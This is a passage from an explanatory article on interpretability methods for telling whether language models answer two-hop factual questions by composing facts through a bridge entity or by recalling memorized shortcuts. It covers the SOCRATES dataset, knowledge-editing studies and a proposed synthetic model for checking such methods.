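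The route is also less certain here than the task suggests. The answer equals x₁x₂x₃ + x₃ + 1, so a model could multiply x₂ by x₃ first and never calculate the bridge. There is good evidence that this model does calculate it. The logit lens gives the correct bridge an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the thoughts, and the early swaps work. But this evidence comes from the same kinds of method that a known-route test is supposed to check.

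The answer also doesn't always depend on the full value of the bridge, because the last step discards some information about it for 29 of the 49 possible values of x₃. If x₃ is 25, for example, the answer depends only on whether the bridge is odd or even. The study meets part of the composition-only half of the test. Its route is inferred from experiments, and it has no memorized pairs.

### Questions chosen to make a direct route unlikely

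Researchers can't control what a commercial model was trained on, but they can choose questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorized. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes SOCRATES, a dataset of such questions from the group that proposed the consistency score.

One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson is American, so a model could get this right without using the year. The researchers excluded combinations like this one, where a single well-known fact also links the subject to the answer, and wrote roughly 100,000 questions from the rest. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose subject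 and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. This left 7,232 questions. When testing a model, they also removed questions that it could answer without the subject, as Biran and colleagues had done.

Models appeared about three times as good at combining facts on a similar dataset that lacked these precautions. In an older dataset, *Compositional Celebrities*, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public corpus for 85% of the questions.

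The filter makes a memorized pair unlikely, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule one out, because most developers don't release their training data. They could check properly only for OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. The check covered 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training. The model answered 13 of them correctly at some point, even though the subject and answer had not appeared together in any training sequence. In 12 of the 13, it learned both facts first.

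Even a complete search wouldn't prove that the model used the intended bridge. One question OLMo learned to answer asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. The bridge is the Philippines, and the answer is "Lupang Hinirang", a title in Filipino. A model might associate the university with the language and the language with the title, without using a representation of the country. Neither association requires a document that mentions both the university and the anthem.

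SOCRATES supplies half of what the test needs, questions that are probably composition-only, but the paper doesn't measure what share of an answer passes through the bridge entity. Its decoding experiment in Mistral 7B recovered the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The dataset also has fairly few questions that would suit swaps. The best models in the study combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 166 questions are of that type. Another 6,975 have a year as the bridge, and the same models succeeded on about 6% of those.

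The natural comparison would be with questions that use the same relations but whose subjects and answers often appear together. A sound method should attribute a smaller share of those answers to the bridge entity. The share should still be above zero, because frequent co-occurrence makes a direct route likely without removing the compositional one.

### Changing the first fact in the weights

A researcher can also replace the bridge by editing a fact. Instead of patching California into the Dallas prompt, the researcher trains the model on the false claim that Dallas is in California, then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The compositional route should now lead to Sacramento, while a direct route would still lead to Austin. This method doesn't require choosing a layer or position for the swap, but the researcher has to make sure the new fact reaches the computation that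 answers the two-hop question.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for old answers that survive such edits. They applied three editing methods to GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B, using 3,000 chains of two to four facts, and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered all the single-hop questions as edited but still gave the old multi-hop answer. Depending on the model and method, 14.6% to 24.1% of the edited cases failed this way in at least one wording, and 9% to 12% did in all three. The abstract attributes about 20% of failures to shortcuts, but the results give percentages of all edited cases.

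Cases that failed in all three wordings tended to have subjects and answers that often appear together in Wikipedia, as we would expect from a direct route. The researchers' example is a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, where "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times. But training data probably also contains more about the old bridges of famous subjects, which could make those facts harder to overwrite. The same correlation could then appear without any direct route.

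Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts by zeroing the neurons that contributed most to the old multi-hop answers. With one editing method in LLaMA 2, shortcut failures fell from 31.1% to 21.5% of cases, but correct new answers also fell slightly, from 25.0% to 23.8%. With another, shortcut failures fell from 29.3% to 22.1% and correct new answers rose from 17.5% to 20.1%. A neuron that helps the model reach the old answer through the old bridge would also contribute to that answer, so even if zeroing it removes the old answer, that doesn't show that a direct route had produced it.

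The weak point is the assumption that an edit has worked if the model answers the single-hop question correctly. Zhang and colleagues argued that an edit to shallow layers can leave the old fact in the deeper layers that two-hop questions use. Shi found that fine-tuned models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time but often kept the old bridge in the two-hop question. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning increased the share of questions where the layer 24 vector at the bridge's position was closer to the new entity than to the old one, but only from 23% to 38%.

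This difference was correlated with accuracy. Shi sorted questions by whether the bridge was closer to the new entity in most of the layers where the second hop uses it. Across three models and three training methods that had not moved the bridge reliably, accuracy was 36% to 45% when the bridge was closer to the new entity and 14% to 24% when it was not. The bridge may be easier to move on questions that are also easier to answer, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the bridge caused the difference in accuracy. But the patches described earlier inserted the new bridge and raised accuracy, which makes a causal explanation much more likely.

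Shi also ran the reverse experiment, putting the old entity back into models trained to match the bridge to their own reading of the new entity. Accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. This is close to a composition-only test. An edit about someone's new citizenship shouldn't teach the model a direct link between that person and the new country's head of state, so removing the new bridge should remove almost all of the correct new answers. Some of the remaining 12–31% is probably lucky guessing or lenient scoring, since inserting an unrelated entity into other fine-tuned models still left accuracy as high as 20%. The patch may also have missed part of the new bridge. For 31 of the 213 questions, the answer appeared as a word in the editing text, for example in the phrase "which Asian country", so a direct link is possible in those cases.

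Neither editing study includes memory-only questions. Ju and colleagues found cases where a direct route is plausible but didn't independently establish that the model used it. Shi's new answers are close to composition-only, but the experiments measure accuracy, not the bridge's share of the margin.

Edits also change more than the target fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on one new fact, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation, and 83% of those about unrelated facts. The change in margin after an edit would include the effects of this damage.

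### Why did the old answer survive?

In one of Shi's examples, an edit taught the model that gelato comes from Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned model still answered Rome. It may have gone from gelato to Italy to Rome because the edit didn't change the intermediate entity it used, or it may have gone directly from gelato to Rome. Asking where gelato comes from doesn't show which route the model took, because it can answer "Portugal" in either case.

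A patch can help separate the two explanations. If inserting the representation of Portugal at the bridge's position changes the answer to Lisbon, the edit had probably failed to reach the bridge. If the answer stays Rome, a direct route becomes more plausible, provided the same patch works on questions whose subject and answer aren't strongly associated. Shi reports accuracy on the new answers after such patches, but this doesn't show how often the model kept the old answer.

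A researcher could also change the second hop from the capital to the telephone code. Gelato and Rome often appear together, but gelato and +39, Italy's code, probably don't. A model that still uses Italy as the bridge should answer both questions with Italian facts. A model with a direct link to Rome and a successfully edited bridge should give Rome as the capital but +351, Portugal's code, as the telephone code. This test needs no access to the model's internal state, but it works only if the model knows both codes.

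Some wrong answers fit neither explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning and a method that added examples of reasoning both produced many errors in which the model named the new bridge, such as "Latvia" when asked for an official language. In another of Shi's examples, after an edit changed the creator of Hannibal Lecter, both versions of the model gave the creator's country of origin as Italy. Shi attributes this to the old bridge, but the character's real creator, Thomas Harris, is American, so the old bridge should have led to the United States. It seems more likely that the model associated Lecter directly with Italy, where much of the novel *Hannibal* is set.

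### Training a known mixture

None of these studies trained a model to use a known mixture of both routes and then recovered the proportions. The fine-tuning that put subjects and answers in the same text was a step in this direction, but it didn't set or measure the share of either route.

Training a model on half chains and half memorized pairs wouldn't be enough. That would fix the proportion of questions of each kind, which is useful for checking an average, but not how much each route contributes to a single answer. A researcher could control this by building a model from two small networks that feed the same upper layers:

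1. Train a bridge network that receives the subject and the first relation and outputs only a vector for the bridge.
2. Train a pair network that receives the subject and both relations and outputs a vector for the memorized answer. Don't teach it the single facts.
3. Add the two vectors and train the upper layers to answer from the sum. Vary the strength of each network during this training, so that the model works with different mixtures.
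4. Give both networks the original subject, then give both the counterfactual subject, and then give each network a different subject in the two possible ways. This produces the true margins for all four runs.
5. Apply the method under test to the combined vector, without access to the separate networks, and compare its margins with the true ones.

In step 4, the researcher knows what each route carries without finding the bridge inside a vector. Suppose the true margins are 8, −2, 4 and −8, as in the first invented example, so the bridge's share by noising is 62.5%. A method that also moved some of the pair network's information might measure −4 instead of −2. It would then give a share of 12/16, or 75%, which the researcher would know is 12.5 percentage points too high.

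Turning off the pair network gives composition-only questions, and turning off the bridge network gives memory-only ones. The routes can also interact, because the upper layers learn how to combine the two vectors. Compiled models would make the test too easy, because the effects in them are nearly always additive.

For memory-only questions, the donor should be another memory-only run, so that the swap introduces only what the counterfactual question would have produced. If the original run contains no bridge, inserting one from another run could make the model use the compositional route and change its answer. The swap would then measure what the model can do when given a bridge, rather than how it answered the original question.

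Such a model would still be simpler than a pretrained one, where both routes may share their early layers. Researchers could test the methods on a pretrained model at the two extremes by teaching it about fictional people. For some people, they would teach only the first fact, such as where the person works, and ask about something the model already knows about that place. For others, they would teach only the answer to the two-hop question. They could teach both for a third group, but repeating one fact more often wouldn't let them set each route's share of the answer, so only the first two groups would have known values to compare with the estimates.
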